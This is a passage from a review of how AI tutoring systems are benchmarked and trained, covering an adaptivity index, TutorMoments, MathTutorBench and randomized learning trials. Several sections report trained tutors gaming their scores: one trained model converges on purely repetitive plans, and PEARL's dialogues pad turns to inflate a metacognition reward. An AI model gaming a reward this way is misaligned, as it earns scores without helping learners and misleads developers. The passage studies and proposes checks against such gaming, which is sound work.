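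Thirty-one educators blindly rated plans for 38 cases on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first round, Gemini wrote all the plans. In the second, several weeks later, the researchers replaced the plans for the 30 cases with the lowest index with the trained model's plans and kept the other eight unchanged.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Index, 30 corrected cases | +0.05 | +0.42 |
| Educators' rating, 30 corrected cases | 4.46 | 3.03 |
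| Educators' rating, 8 unaltered cases | 4.39 | 4.51 |

The switch from Gemini to Qwen does not explain the higher index, because Qwen scored only +0.06 on the same 30 cases before training.

### Why the best plan repeats itself

One of the five choices is the kind of thinking an activity asks for. Suppose a learner is building a skill and only has to remember and understand the material. Averaging the two tables that apply gives these scores:

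| Type of activity | Score |
|---|---|
| Form a first picture of the idea | 0.25 |
| Practise it repeatedly | 0.75 |
| Apply it in a new context | −0.50 |
| Connect it with other ideas | −0.75 |

A teacher might start with an activity that gives students a picture of the idea, follow it with three practice activities and end with one that uses the idea in a new context. That plan scores (0.25 + 3 × 0.75 − 0.50) ÷ 5 = 0.40. Replacing the first activity with more practice raises the score to 0.50, and replacing the last one as well raises it to 0.75. No plan can score higher, because the score is an average and no single activity scores more than 0.75.

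The same thing happens whatever numbers the tables contain, so more accurate tables would not help.

The index assumes that the learner doesn't change during the sequence, so the researchers tried to fix it by rescoring the plans as if the learner made progress. Pure repetition was then the best plan for only 45 of the 432 possible combinations of learner facts. But the trained model's plans still scored slightly higher than the originals (0.34 to 0.27), so the revised index still didn't match the educators' judgments.

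They also conclude that a model can reach a high index only through repetition, which goes further than their evidence. They trained four other versions of Qwen that kept some variety, and the best reached 0.25 on the training cases, compared with 0.40 for the repetitive version and about 0.19 before training. But each of these versions corrected only one of the five choices, and nobody trained a model to improve all five while keeping the variety.

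### What a test on unseen learners missed

The researchers also ran the trained model on 200 learners who were not in its training data. The index rose by 0.12, from 0.30 to 0.42, compared with a rise of about 0.21 on the training cases. The carry-over ratio is a little under 0.6, so a developer could reasonably report a partial success.

Yet all 200 plans were fully repetitive. The model also chose repeated practice as the type of thinking for every learner, whatever they already knew. The score for that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but the overall score for adapting to learners still rose because scores on the other four choices improved.

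The model may have stopped adapting this choice to the learner because the descriptions barely indicate how far along the learner is. When the researchers asked Gemini and the untrained Qwen to identify the learner's stage, agreement with the intended answer was close to chance (kappa of 0.16 and 0.05). A simple classifier based on the words in the text also scored only 0.15.

### How much the educators' ratings prove

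The trained model's plans differed from Gemini's in their wording as well as their choices. Each choice came with a short description. The researchers took the training descriptions from a bank of 100 stock phrases that mentioned no particular learner, and the trained model copied these phrases word for word in 748 of its 750 descriptions for the 30 cases. Generic text may therefore explain some of the fall in ratings.

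The educators' comments help separate the two causes. In a sample that two people coded by hand, educators named repetition in 19% to 25% of their comments on the weakest aspect of a corrected plan. Those plans were rated 2.2 on average. Plans whose comments did not mention repetition averaged 3.2, still far below the original 4.46. Repetition clearly bothered some educators, but it may not account for most of the fall. The researchers suggest repeating the test with the new choices and the model's own descriptions, which would settle how much of the fall repetition caused.

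The educators also saw corrected plans only for cases used in training, so no human rated the plans for unseen learners. Nobody rated plans from the untrained Qwen either. The raters all had a degree in education, but they were graduate students, not practising teachers.

The researchers gave the model repetitive plans to copy because those plans had the highest index, so the model did not discover repetition by itself. The experiment shows that choosing plans by the index favors repetition, but not whether a model trained by trial and error would become repetitive, or how soon.

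### A valid measure and a safe training target

Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a metric can describe existing tutors accurately and still be harmful to train on. People validate a metric on replies that tutors already write, but training pushes the tutor towards whatever scores highest, which may be unlike anything in the validation data. In Gemini's plans, the most common option for each choice appeared in about half of the five activities. A metric that worked well on such plans could still fail completely on plans with no variety.

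The argument is sound, but this study is weak evidence for its first half, because the index had not been shown to work on ordinary plans either. Before training, the educators rated the 30 lowest-scoring plans 4.46 and the eight highest-scoring ones 4.39. Across all 38, the index had no significant relationship with the ratings. A real relationship might not have shown up because 90% of the ratings were a 4 or a 5, but the index may also never have measured what educators value.

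Other scorers have the same gap. For instance, MathTutorBench showed that its reward model was accurate on replies by human tutors, but an AI tutor trained to score highly under that model may write replies unlike any of those.

### TutorMoments

A scorer that always rewards the same behaviour encourages a fixed habit. In TutorMoments, the right behaviour depends on the student. Ai2 divided the benchmark's 520 moments evenly between those where teachers thought the student needed support and those where the student was ready for harder thinking.

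In one session from this data, a student said they needed no help with a new problem, but the tutor led them through every step with guiding questions. A teacher who annotated the session objected that this took away the student's chance to make sense of the problem independently. Those questions would earn credit on many tutoring benchmarks.

*When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, tests a model by having it read the real session up to the chosen moment and then take over as tutor for three turns. Claude Opus 4.6 plays the student and can see the whole original session, which helps it keep the student's misconceptions. Claude Opus 4.8 then judges whether the tutor gave support, pushed for harder thinking or helped more than necessary. To score, the tutor has to give support at a support moment and ask for harder thinking at a challenge moment, without helping too much in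 either case.

Each model took the test with two prompts. The plain prompt asks for excellent tutoring and leaves the model to decide what that involves, while the informed prompt explains the trade-off that the scorer measures. The table gives the results published in August 2026, with the plain prompt first and the informed second.

| Tutor | Right support | Right challenge | Avoids too much help |
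|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.62 → 0.86 | 0.21 → 0.83 | 0.46 → 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.57 → 0.83 | 0.09 → 0.79 | 0.44 → 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.22 → 0.71 | 0.55 → 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.72 → 0.89 | 0.16 → 0.65 | 0.60 → 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.27 → 0.77 | 0.05 → 0.53 | 0.17 → 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.49 → 0.71 | 0.09 → 0.49 | 0.38 → 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.18 → 0.74 | 0.02 → 0.40 | 0.19 → 0.60 |
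| Human tutors | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The average challenge score rose from 0.12 to 0.63 without any training. Telling a model what the test looks for can evidently raise its score considerably. This is another reason to test the base model with an informed prompt before crediting training with a gain.

The models could have scored higher without adapting to the student. A tutor can give support and push for harder thinking in the same replay without losing points, so one that always offers a small hint and then asks for an explanation could do well at both kinds of moment. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues compared each tutor's mix of moves at the two kinds of moment using KL divergence, which is zero when the mixes are identical.

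Human tutors scored about 0.18 on this measure. The informed prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from about 0.14 to 0.33, so it treated the two situations more differently than before. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 0.18 even though its challenge score had quadrupled, which suggests that it changed its behaviour in much the same way at both kinds of moment. These figures come from only about 50 moments of each kind, so small differences between models mean little.

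Most of the informed models also asked students to justify their answers between 2.8 and 5.1 times as often as the human tutors did. According to Ai2, human tutors used a wider range of teaching moves and were much more likely to step back and let students work alone. Asking "how did you get that?" could become a habit that this benchmark rewards, much as other benchmarks reward guiding questions.

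The human scores do not show that models tutor better than people, because the teachers deliberately picked moments where the tutoring could have gone better. The scorer also caught only 55% of the human tutors' attempts to push for harder thinking that teachers had noted. When several teachers commented on what a moment needed, they were unanimous about 68% of the time on support and 63% on challenge.

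The scores may also be biased toward Claude models, which play the student, judge the replies, and have the two highest challenge scores. Having another company's model score the same replays would show whether the choice of judge affects the ranking.

### Removing information about the learner

A tester can also look for a fixed habit without scoring the replies, by removing a fact about the learner and seeing whether the reply changes. Borchers and Shou (2025) tried this in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?* with 75 moments from Lynnette, a program that teaches children to solve equations. Parents were helping their children use it, and the language model had to suggest what the parent could say.

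The full prompt contained five kinds of information: the child's correct steps, the child's wrong steps, the hints the program had shown, the next step it recommended and the skills involved. The researchers removed one kind at a time, which gave six versions of the prompt for each moment, including the full one. They ran all six on three models from 2024 (Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o) and collected 1,350 replies.

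They then turned each reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and tested whether removing the information changed the replies by more than chance. In the only significant result from the 15 tests, Llama 3 70B's replies changed when the child's wrong steps were missing (p = 0.035). With 15 independent tests, there is a 54% chance of at least one significant result by luck, so this is weak evidence that the model was using the information.

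But the test could easily have missed real adaptation. As the paper describes it, the researchers compared replies to the same moment with and without the information, and measured how far apart they were. They then compared this distance with the distance between replies paired at random, most of which came from different moments. Removing the child's mistakes would have counted as significant only if it changed the reply more than switching to another child and another equation did. A better baseline is the distance between two replies to the same full prompt, which differ only because the model's output is partly random. With that change, the method would suit any current tutor.

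Borchers and Shou also used a classifier that recognises good tutoring practice. It classified 68% of Llama 3 8B's responses to errors as good practice, compared with 55% for GPT-4o and 47% for Llama 3 70B, though the gap between Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o is within the margin of error. Llama 3 8B, the smallest model, often gave generic replies. For a child who did not know how to remove the constant from 4x − 2 = 6, it suggested asking what the child thought they should do next to solve for x. This reasonable question would suit almost any equation, so a tutor could score well with this classifier without using any information about the child.

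### Dialogues that grow longer

A simple count, such as the number of rounds in a dialogue, can reveal a change that the score does not. PEARL's dialogues grew from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds during reinforcement learning. More than half of the rise in score that Chang and colleagues measured at that step came from metacognition, which went from 57.9 to 90.8. This part of the score rewards a tutor for asking students to explain and check their work and for summarizing the method at the end. These take extra turns, so a tutor can score higher by keeping the conversation going.

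Longer dialogues are a warning sign, but they aren't proof of gaming, since a patient tutor may need more time. The effect of the length penalty is more informative. It reduces the reward a little for each turn beyond the shortest completed dialogue on the same problem. For example, a reward of 0.9 with ten extra turns becomes

0.8 + 0.1 × 0.98^10 = 0.88.

The penalty cannot reduce this reward below 0.8. Even this small penalty shortened the average dialogue by more than half, from 15.0 rounds, without lowering the average score, which suggests that many of the extra rounds were padding.

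Some may have been useful, though, since adaptivity fell by 3.2 points, along with guidance, when the dialogues got shorter.

### When training and test share a rule

Sherpa's training and the MathTutorBench scorer both include some version of the rule that a tutor should not give the answer away. Srinivasa and colleagues apply it in TutorBench when the student has asked only for a hint. A tutor that learned only this rule might improve on several benchmarks, which would look like broad carry-over.

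One result suggests that the shared rule about answers could matter a lot. Xu and colleagues trained one version of Sherpa only with the student who has no preferences. This version scored 73.4% on the MathTutorBench teaching average, compared with 79.2% for the full tutor. It made 78% of the full tutor's gain on that measure, but only about a sixth of the gain in the accuracy of simulated students. Most of the improvement on MathTutorBench therefore did not require learning to teach different kinds of student. This doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, because the training also rewarded helping the student to succeed.

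A more direct test would be to give the base model one extra instruction, never to state the final answer, and rerun the benchmark. If the base model scored 50% without the instruction and 65% with it, and the trained tutor scored 70%, the instruction alone could account for 15 of the tutor's 20-point gain. A developer can also split existing results by whether the base model gave away the answer. If the tutor outperforms the base model only on items where the base model did so, the tutor has probably learned little beyond withholding answers.

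The teachers in the Sherpa study, who did not use the benchmark's scorer, also clearly preferred the full tutor to its base model. Their most common reason was that its guidance fitted the approach the student had asked for. This makes it unlikely that the whole gain is a quirk of one reward model.

However, teachers may share the same convention. The students in these conversations also asked for specific help, such as comparing two approaches, so a base model that simply solved the problem both ignored the request and revealed the answer. The comparison does not show that withholding answers is right for a student who needs to see a full solution.

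In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues examined 9,490 chats from tutoring benchmarks and from real use. They found that real students took up the tutor's scaffolding much less often than the benchmarks assume, and frequently ignored it to pursue their own goals, which the researchers argue isn't necessarily bad for learning. A tutor that answers every request with another guiding question could do well with a cooperative simulated student and be of little use to a real one who wants to check an answer.

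### Six checks, in order

The first check takes an afternoon and the later ones take more work, so it makes sense to do them in this order.

1. **Score a fixed template.** Give every item the same reply, such as "What do you think the next step is, and why?", and see how it scores. For the adaptivity index, the answer follows from the published tables. A plan that uses the same five options in every activity, for every learner, can average about 0.38 when the cases are evenly spread. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read each case, averaged 0.29. A template that ignores the learner therefore beats a leading model on a measure of adaptation. This check would have exposed the problem before any training.

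2. **Use a second scorer.** It should have had no part in the training and should come from a different model family, or be a group of teachers. The order of the tutors matters as much as the size of the gain, as PEARL's disputed lead over GPT-5.1 showed. Two scorers can still share a convention, so at least one should reward a different kind of teaching.

3. **Add items where the convention is wrong.** Suppose the student in the croissant problem has already found the mistake and reached $32. The tutor should confirm the answer and move on, and another question about how many croissants each sandwich needs would waste the student's time. Another item could have a student who has failed three times and asks to see a worked example. Teachers should agree on the right response before anyone runs the tutor. If the trained tutor does worse than its base model on these items, it has probably learned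 the convention as a fixed habit.

4. **Test pairs of learners.** Write two items that are identical except for one fact, such as whether this is the student's first attempt or their fourth, and count how often the tutor's reply changes in the direction teachers recommend. Some pairs should differ only in something irrelevant, like the student's name, to show how much replies vary anyway. Before using a pair, check that a reader can find the relevant fact in the text. The learners' stage in the adaptivity study would have failed this check.

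5. **Record measures that don't count towards the score.** Useful ones include the length of the dialogue, how often the tutor repeats the same move, the share of replies that end in a question and how many of the student's own words the tutor uses. Compare them before and after training. They should also stay out of the training reward, because a tutor can learn to satisfy them too.

6. **Publish the top-scoring answer.** For a simple index, the benchmark's builders can calculate it. For a reward model or an LLM judge, they can generate several hundred replies to an item and keep the one with the highest score. A teacher should then read it. If the teacher would not want a student to receive that reply, the benchmark may still be useful for comparing existing tutors, but developers should not train on its score.

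## Checking benchmark gains against what people learn

A tutor could pass all six checks without helping anyone learn, because the checks only show whether a higher score reflects teaching that experts would approve of. Finding out whether people learn from that teaching requires a study of learners.

### Five levels of evidence

Adak and colleagues sorted the 88 tutoring studies in their review by the strongest claim about learners that each one supports.

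| Level | What the study shows | Studies that stop at this level | Studies that reach at least this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A component works, or replies have some measured property | 12 | 88 |
| 2 | The teaching is good by some pedagogical standard | 49 | 76 |
| 3 | The tutor changes what happens next in a task or conversation | 17 | 27 |
| 4 | People learn | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | People can apply what they learned elsewhere, or still know it later | 1 | 1 |

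MathTutorBench is at level 2. Teachers' preferences between replies and educators' ratings of lesson plans would also count as level 2. The PedagogicalRL study is at level 3 because it measured whether simulated students went on to solve the problem.

Most of the studies never tested learning, so these figures don't show that 78 of the 88 tutors failed to teach. Many of the studies had no reason to test it, such as papers about a scorer or a simulated student, which make no claim that anyone learned anything. A fairer comparison uses only the 34 studies that reported some outcome for the learner or the task, and ten of those measured human learning. The levels rank claims, not quality, so a careful study at level 2 can be better research than a careless one at level 4.

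The gap is wider for trained tutors. Fifteen of the 88 studies trained or optimised a tutor, and the review's study-by-study table places only one of them at level 4 or above. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is that study, and it used training to improve the choice of the next practice problem, not what the tutor said. So none of the studies that trained a tutor to write better replies tested whether people learned more from those replies.

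### What a learning claim needs

A study that claims a tutor helps people learn should randomly assign which students use the tutor. Students who choose to use one may be more motivated than others, or further behind, and either difference could explain their results.

The study also has to state what the comparison group did. If students who used the tutor learn more than students who did no practice, the result may only show that practice helps. A harder test is to give the comparison group the same practice problems with worked solutions. To find out whether a training gain matters to learners, the study should give the comparison group the base model with the same prompt.

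Learners should then take a test on new problems without the tutor. A student who reaches $32 in the croissant problem may have just followed the hints. A better test would ask how many packs of six buns are needed for 15 people to eat two hot dogs each. A student who still allows two buns for each hot dog will answer ten instead of five.

Finally, students can do well on a test straight after a lesson and forget the material within days, so the study needs a second test at least a week later.

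### Better practice, worse exams

A trial by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, shows why students have to be tested without AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. One group practised with textbooks and class notes. A second had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and a third had GPT Tutor, a version with safeguards that gave guidance instead of answers. All three groups later took an exam without AI.

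| Group | Practice score, compared with textbook group | Unaided exam score, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference |

Both AI groups did far better than the textbook group during practice, but on the exam neither did better and the GPT Base group did worse. The researchers attribute the worse result to students using GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice.

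Like the first column, the success rates of most simulated students measure performance with help. The trial also tests a common convention of tutoring benchmarks, that tutors should give guidance instead of answers. Doing so seems to have prevented the harm, but it did not teach students more than a textbook did. The trial took place in one school with a 2023 model, so a better tutor might teach more.

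### Gains on unaided tests

Other trials have found that students learn more with AI. In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave Harvard undergraduates two physics lessons in random order, one in a well-designed active-learning class and one with an AI tutor built for the course. Students gained roughly twice as much from the AI lesson, according to the summary in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026). The comparison was demanding because active learning is a strong form of classroom teaching. But students took the test immediately, so the results don't show what they remembered later. A general model with a short prompt might also do much worse than this purpose-built tutor.

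Chung and colleagues ran a much longer trial. High school students in Taipei took a five-month Python course with a chatbot that avoided giving answers until students had made a real effort. An algorithm chose the difficulty of each practice problem for a randomly selected half of the students, using their attempts and chatbot conversations to estimate what they knew. The other half worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. At the end, everyone took a written exam without digital devices.

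The group with adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, a gain that would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The margin of error is about 0.13, so the true gain could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.28. The researchers say this may equal six to nine months of schooling, but Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

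Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students with some Python experience gained almost nothing (0.008). This difference of 0.207 could be due to chance, because the published p-values imply a margin of error of roughly 0.27. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who took part. It excludes those who dropped out, were flagged for cheating or took a version of the course that was not comparable. Drop-out rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

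This trial shows that students can learn different amounts from the same tutor model. A benchmark that scores replies would have given both groups' tutor the same score, yet their exam results differed. The groups completed almost the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues think this extra engagement explains the gain, but they cannot be sure because they did not assign engagement at random. The trial also does not show whether the chatbot itself helped anyone, because both groups had it.

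### When students don't use the tutor

Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the learning platform Khan Academy, withholds answers and asks guiding questions. Oreopoulos and Low tested it for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which in most schools included practice software without an AI tutor.

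In the grades that used Khanmigo, scores on the district's regular maths test rose by 1.3 more national percentile ranks per term than in the comparison grades. That is about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, or 0.08 in the second year. The trial cannot separate the tutor's effect from that of the practice problems. Students gained about 0.007 standard deviations per hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found an average gain of about 0.005 per hour, and 0.009 in the classrooms that used their time best. The tutor may therefore have added little or nothing.

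One likely reason is that students rarely talked to Khanmigo. The researchers matched messages to practice records for 563 students in the second year. Of these students, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Of the messages, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but there was no detectable change in how often students wrote.

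Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a study with a similar outcome. Students barely used the platform, and giving them a human tutor as well did not make them more likely to log on.

MathTutorBench and TutorBench both start with a student who is already talking to the tutor. In the Tennessee schools, most mistakes led to no conversation, so even a much better reply would have helped with only a minority of them. When these students do write, a typical message is a bare answer, which gives the tutor far less information than the articulate explanations in many benchmark items.

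### Guided steps or a worked solution

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tried to overcome low use by making the tutor step in after mistakes. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils in the same Tennessee district spent one class period on NUMI, a maths practice platform built for the study. NUMI randomly gave each pupil an AI tutor or no AI. After a mistake, the AI tutor usually guided the pupil through the problem step by step, while pupils without it saw a worked solution. NUMI also required a random half of the pupils to give three correct answers in a row before moving on.

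A week later, pupils took a four-question test without help. Two questions covered the topic they had practised, and two covered a topic that other pupils had practised. The researchers focus on pupils with the three-in-a-row rule and on the first exercise, which nearly everyone reached. For these pupils, the AI tutor had clear effects during practice:

- After a mistake, the next answer was right 8.5 percentage points more often.
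- Pupils needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a right answer.
- Getting there took almost three minutes longer.

The effect a week later was much smaller. On the question about the practised exercise, 40.2% of pupils with the AI tutor answered correctly, compared with 37.0% of those without it (p = 0.065). The interval for this difference runs from about zero to 6 points. There was almost no difference on the matching question from the other topic, so the AI group was not simply better at maths. The three-in-a-row rule raised the share of pupils who managed three in a row during practice by 28.7 points, but on its own it had no detectable effect a week later.

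This is the only level 5 study in the review by Adak and colleagues, and it qualifies because of the delay. The test questions were new but of the same type as the practice questions, so the study provides little evidence about whether pupils could use the method in an unfamiliar problem.

The trial also comes close to testing whether tutors should hold back solutions. A worked solution would score badly on MathTutorBench, yet pupils who saw one after each mistake did nearly as well a week later as those guided by the AI tutor. The AI tutor may still be slightly better, particularly as slow page loading in the first few days probably lowered its results, but one class period and four questions are not enough to tell.

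A trial described by Oreopoulos and Low, and also by Oreopoulos and colleagues, gives some support to guiding questions. A language model suggested replies to human tutors as they taught. The tutors asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, and their students were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The suggestions could have improved the teaching in other ways, so the guiding questions may not have caused the gain.

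### AI and human tutors

In December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment reported in *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* that teaching maths with AI is fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Speed and accuracy describe the tutor, while effectiveness can mean either how well pupils do on a later test or how good the lessons look to experts. Only a result from a later test would reach level 4. A gap between AI and human tutors also does not show which AI tutor teaches best, so it cannot validate a benchmark ranking.

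The finding fits the wider evidence. Oreopoulos and Low put the average effect of human tutoring programmes at about 0.3 standard deviations, several times the effect in their Khanmigo trial. The two figures come from different pupils and different comparisons, so the ratio is only a rough guide. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, similarly concludes that AI-led tutoring does not yet have the kind of evidence that supports intensive human tutoring.

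One small trial found the opposite. In 2025, 165 students aged 13 to 15 used the maths platform Eedi, which randomly gave them a human tutor, Google's LearnLM or pre-written hints in each tutoring session. According to the SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes*, students later succeeded on harder topics 66% of the time after LearnLM, 61% after a human tutor and 56% after the hints. Success on harder topics is closer to learner transfer than a retry of the same problem. But human tutors checked LearnLM's messages before students saw them, and approved 76.4% with little or no editing, so the result applies to a supervised AI tutor. In such a small trial, the 5-point gap between LearnLM and human tutors may also be due to chance.

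### Scaffolding and exam results

These trials compare whole tutors or whole programmes, so they rarely show which teaching habit caused the difference. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied how much of the work a reply leaves to the student. In the study, 203 students on a university AI course used GPT-4o-mini for programming assignments. The model's only instruction was to be a helpful assistant. A classifier graded 14,637 of its replies from 0 (no real help) to 4 (a complete solution).

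Of the replies, 55% were complete solutions, 40% were detailed explanations, and only 2.3% were hints or prompts to think. Students most often followed an explanation with a question about a concept, and a complete solution with a request for the model to write something else.

The researchers then used each student's earlier results and the kinds of messages the student had sent to predict scores on three exams taken without AI. Adding the average level of help to these predictors explained only 1 to 2 percentage points more of the variation in scores, and none of the three increases was statistically significant. More direct help went with slightly higher scores on two exams and slightly lower scores on the third.

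The study found no reliable link between scaffolding and exam results, but it was poorly suited to detecting one. Almost every student got very direct help, so there were hardly any well-scaffolded students to compare them with. The classifier also agreed with human labels on only 75% of replies, which would make any real link harder to detect. And the level of help wasn't randomly assigned, so a link could have had other causes, such as weaker students asking for more solutions. Lee and colleagues conclude more narrowly that a change in a tutor's behaviour and a change in learning need separate tests.

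### Does a higher benchmark rank mean more learning?

None of these trials ranked several tutor models both by benchmark score and by how much people learned. The trial by Bastani and colleagues comes closest, because two of its groups used tutors built on the same model. GPT Tutor would probably have scored higher than GPT Base on a benchmark that penalizes giving away answers, and its students also scored higher on the exam. But this is only one pair, and GPT Base harmed learning, whereas developers usually need to choose between tutors that are both reasonably good.

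LearnLM is another partial case. Its models did well both on MathTutorBench and in the Eedi trial, but the trial included only one language model, so it cannot show whether students would have learned less from one that ranked lower on the benchmark.

A study that tested the link directly could work like this:

1. Choose five tutors with widely spaced benchmark scores. Include one trained tutor and its base model, and one pair that two benchmarks are likely to rank in opposite orders. ChatGPT's study mode and plain GPT-5 would be a good pair, since TutorBench favours plain GPT-5 and the MathTutorBench scorer tends to favour questions.
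2. Publish the benchmark scores before the trial starts, so that nobody can pick the benchmark that happens to match the results.
3. Randomly assign individual pupils to one of the five tutors or to practice with worked solutions. Give every group the same problems in the same order and the same amount of time.
4. Start the tutor automatically after each mistake.
5. Test pupils without help on new problems, once at the end of the course and again a month later.
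6. Compare the order of the tutors on the delayed test with their order on each benchmark.

A common rule of thumb gives the sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups,

pupils per group ≈ 16 ÷ d².

The last column of the table assumes that about 74% of the pupils who start end up in the analysis, as in the Taipei trial.

| Difference to detect | Pupils per group | Six groups | Pupils to recruit |
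|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 400 | 2,400 | 3,300 |
| 0.15 | 710 | 4,300 | 5,800 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 9,600 | 13,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 38,000 | 52,000 |

With about 385 students per group, the Taipei trial would detect a true effect of 0.15 only a little more than half the time. Differences between two competent tutors may well be smaller, since the whole Khanmigo programme had an effect of less than 0.10 a year. A realistic study would therefore need roughly 10,000 students. A good pre-test could halve that number if it explained half of the variation in final scores. NUMI had 6,000 students, so a trial on this scale is possible, at least for a single lesson.

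Low use would mean the study had to be much larger. If pupils talked to the tutor only a third as often as planned, and this cut the difference between tutors to a third, the study would need nine times as many pupils.

Five tutors is also close to the minimum. They can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those rankings either match the benchmark's exactly or differ from it by one swap of neighbouring tutors. A benchmark unrelated to learning would come that close about 4% of the time, so a looser match would be weak evidence.

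A developer who can't afford all this could test just one trained tutor against its base model. Detecting a difference of 0.15 would take about 1,400 pupils, and detecting 0.10 would take about 3,200. The test would show whether pupils learn more from the trained tutor than from the base model, but it would not validate the benchmark.
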